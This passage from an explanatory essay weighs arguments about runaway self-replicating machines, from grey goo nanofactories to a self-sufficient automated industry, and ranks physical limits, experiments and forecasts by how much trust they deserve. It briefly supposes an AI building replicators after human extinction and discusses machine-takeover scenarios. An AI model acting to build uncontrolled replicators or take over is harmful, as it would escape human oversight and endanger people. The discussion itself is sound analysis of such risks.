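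Eric Drexler came to consider the runaway replicator scenario an "obsolete distraction". In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that useful nanofactories don't need free-living replicators. A factory the size of a desktop printer, with tiny tools fixed inside it, would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a commercial reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires.

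According to the center's list, which Freitas and Merkle quote, grey goo would have to move around, protect itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light, carry its own blueprints and computers, break down whatever it found into usable material, and build copies from that material. The tools inside a nanofactory would only do the building, and would stop working if removed. This is a good argument against accidental grey goo. Such scenarios can also go wrong without breaking any physical law, as this one did when Drexler assumed that useful machines would resemble bacteria.

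The argument is much weaker against deliberate construction. Freitas and Merkle reply that somebody may still build a replicator even if it is inefficient and unnecessary. The center also warned that grey goo could be useful for blackmail, and that irresponsible hobbyists might release it for the challenge, as some people do with computer viruses. Phoenix and Drexler themselves wanted a ban on building anything like it. A ban could make such replicators less likely to exist when people died out, but it could not stop an AI from building them afterwards.

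Nanofactories of this type could not change through small mutations, so they could not evolve. But this doesn't apply to an engineered microbe, which mutates and can already do everything on the center's list.

The 2004 argument doesn't count for much against a self-sufficient industry either. Phoenix and Drexler expected no runaway replicators because nobody would profit from making them. But companies do stand to profit from automating mines, power plants and chip factories, which is one of the main reasons Cotra expects such an industry soon.

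### Who imagined these futures

In *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin also caution that the early literature may be biased towards dystopia, and that young white men wrote the vast majority of it. Several of these writers imagined people and machines living in partnership but described worse outcomes elsewhere. Only Čapek gave much thought to whether people might control how robots reproduce. For a wider range of futures, from utopia to disaster, Taylor and Dorin recommend a 2017 book by the physicist Max Tegmark.

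The bias toward gloomy scenarios affects which ones people have worked out in detail, though it doesn't make any scenario false. There are many stories in which machines take over, but few in which a regulator keeps them under control or nobody bothers to build them. A takeover may seem likelier than it is because it is familiar.

Inherited ideas can also influence engineering. Von Neumann designed a single complicated machine. The eighteenth-century French physician Théophile de Bordeu thought of the body as a swarm of bees. Taylor and Dorin suggest that someone with that view might have designed a factory of thousands of machines that reproduced only as a group. Doubts about whether one robot could build another may therefore have little bearing on what an industry could do.

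### Which claims deserve most trust

Claims about physical limits have the strongest support. The Earth can radiate only so much heat at a given temperature, whether the heat comes from tiny replicators or giant factories. Satellites measure the heat leaving the planet, and a reading well above what the temperature allows would be evidence against this limit. Forecasts that use the limit are less secure. Freitas's estimate that ecophagy would take months also depends on how much heat a replicator gives off, so a more efficient design would overturn the estimate without breaking any law of physics. Physical limits also can't show that a predicted event will happen, since they would hold even if nobody ever built a replicator.

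Results from models and experiments come next, because they hold only under particular conditions. For example, Hintze found that some populations of small language models stopped evolving because mutants that switched off mutation took over. Hintze plans to release the code when a journal accepts the paper, and other researchers could then repeat the runs. The result would be in doubt if no population stopped evolving in those runs. If populations stopped evolving in the original task but kept evolving when the task changed every few generations, the result would hold but would be a poor guide to machines in a changing world.

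Predictions of what will happen have the least support, because they combine limits and conditional results with guesses about what people and AI will choose to do. The forecasts of self-sufficient AI by Cotra and Lee are an example. Suppose that Cotra's forecast amounts to a 55% chance of arrival by 2036 and Lee's to 5%, and that somebody trusts the two equally. If it arrived by then, their trust in Cotra's view should rise to

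0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.05) ≈ 92%

If it did not, the figure should fall to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.95), or about 32%. A missed date would be fairly mild evidence against Cotra, while an early arrival would be strong evidence against Lee.

Nobody could check a prediction about the centuries after human extinction. Survivors of a collapse might be able to check one, but too late for the result to be much use. People can test only the earlier steps. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend such tests for AI risk in general, with measurements such as how long a system works reliably by itself. For machine replicators, a company could lock everyone out of an automated factory for a year and record each stoppage that the robots couldn't fix. One factory would not show what a whole industry could do, but the record would measure one of the earliest steps instead of leaving it to a guess.
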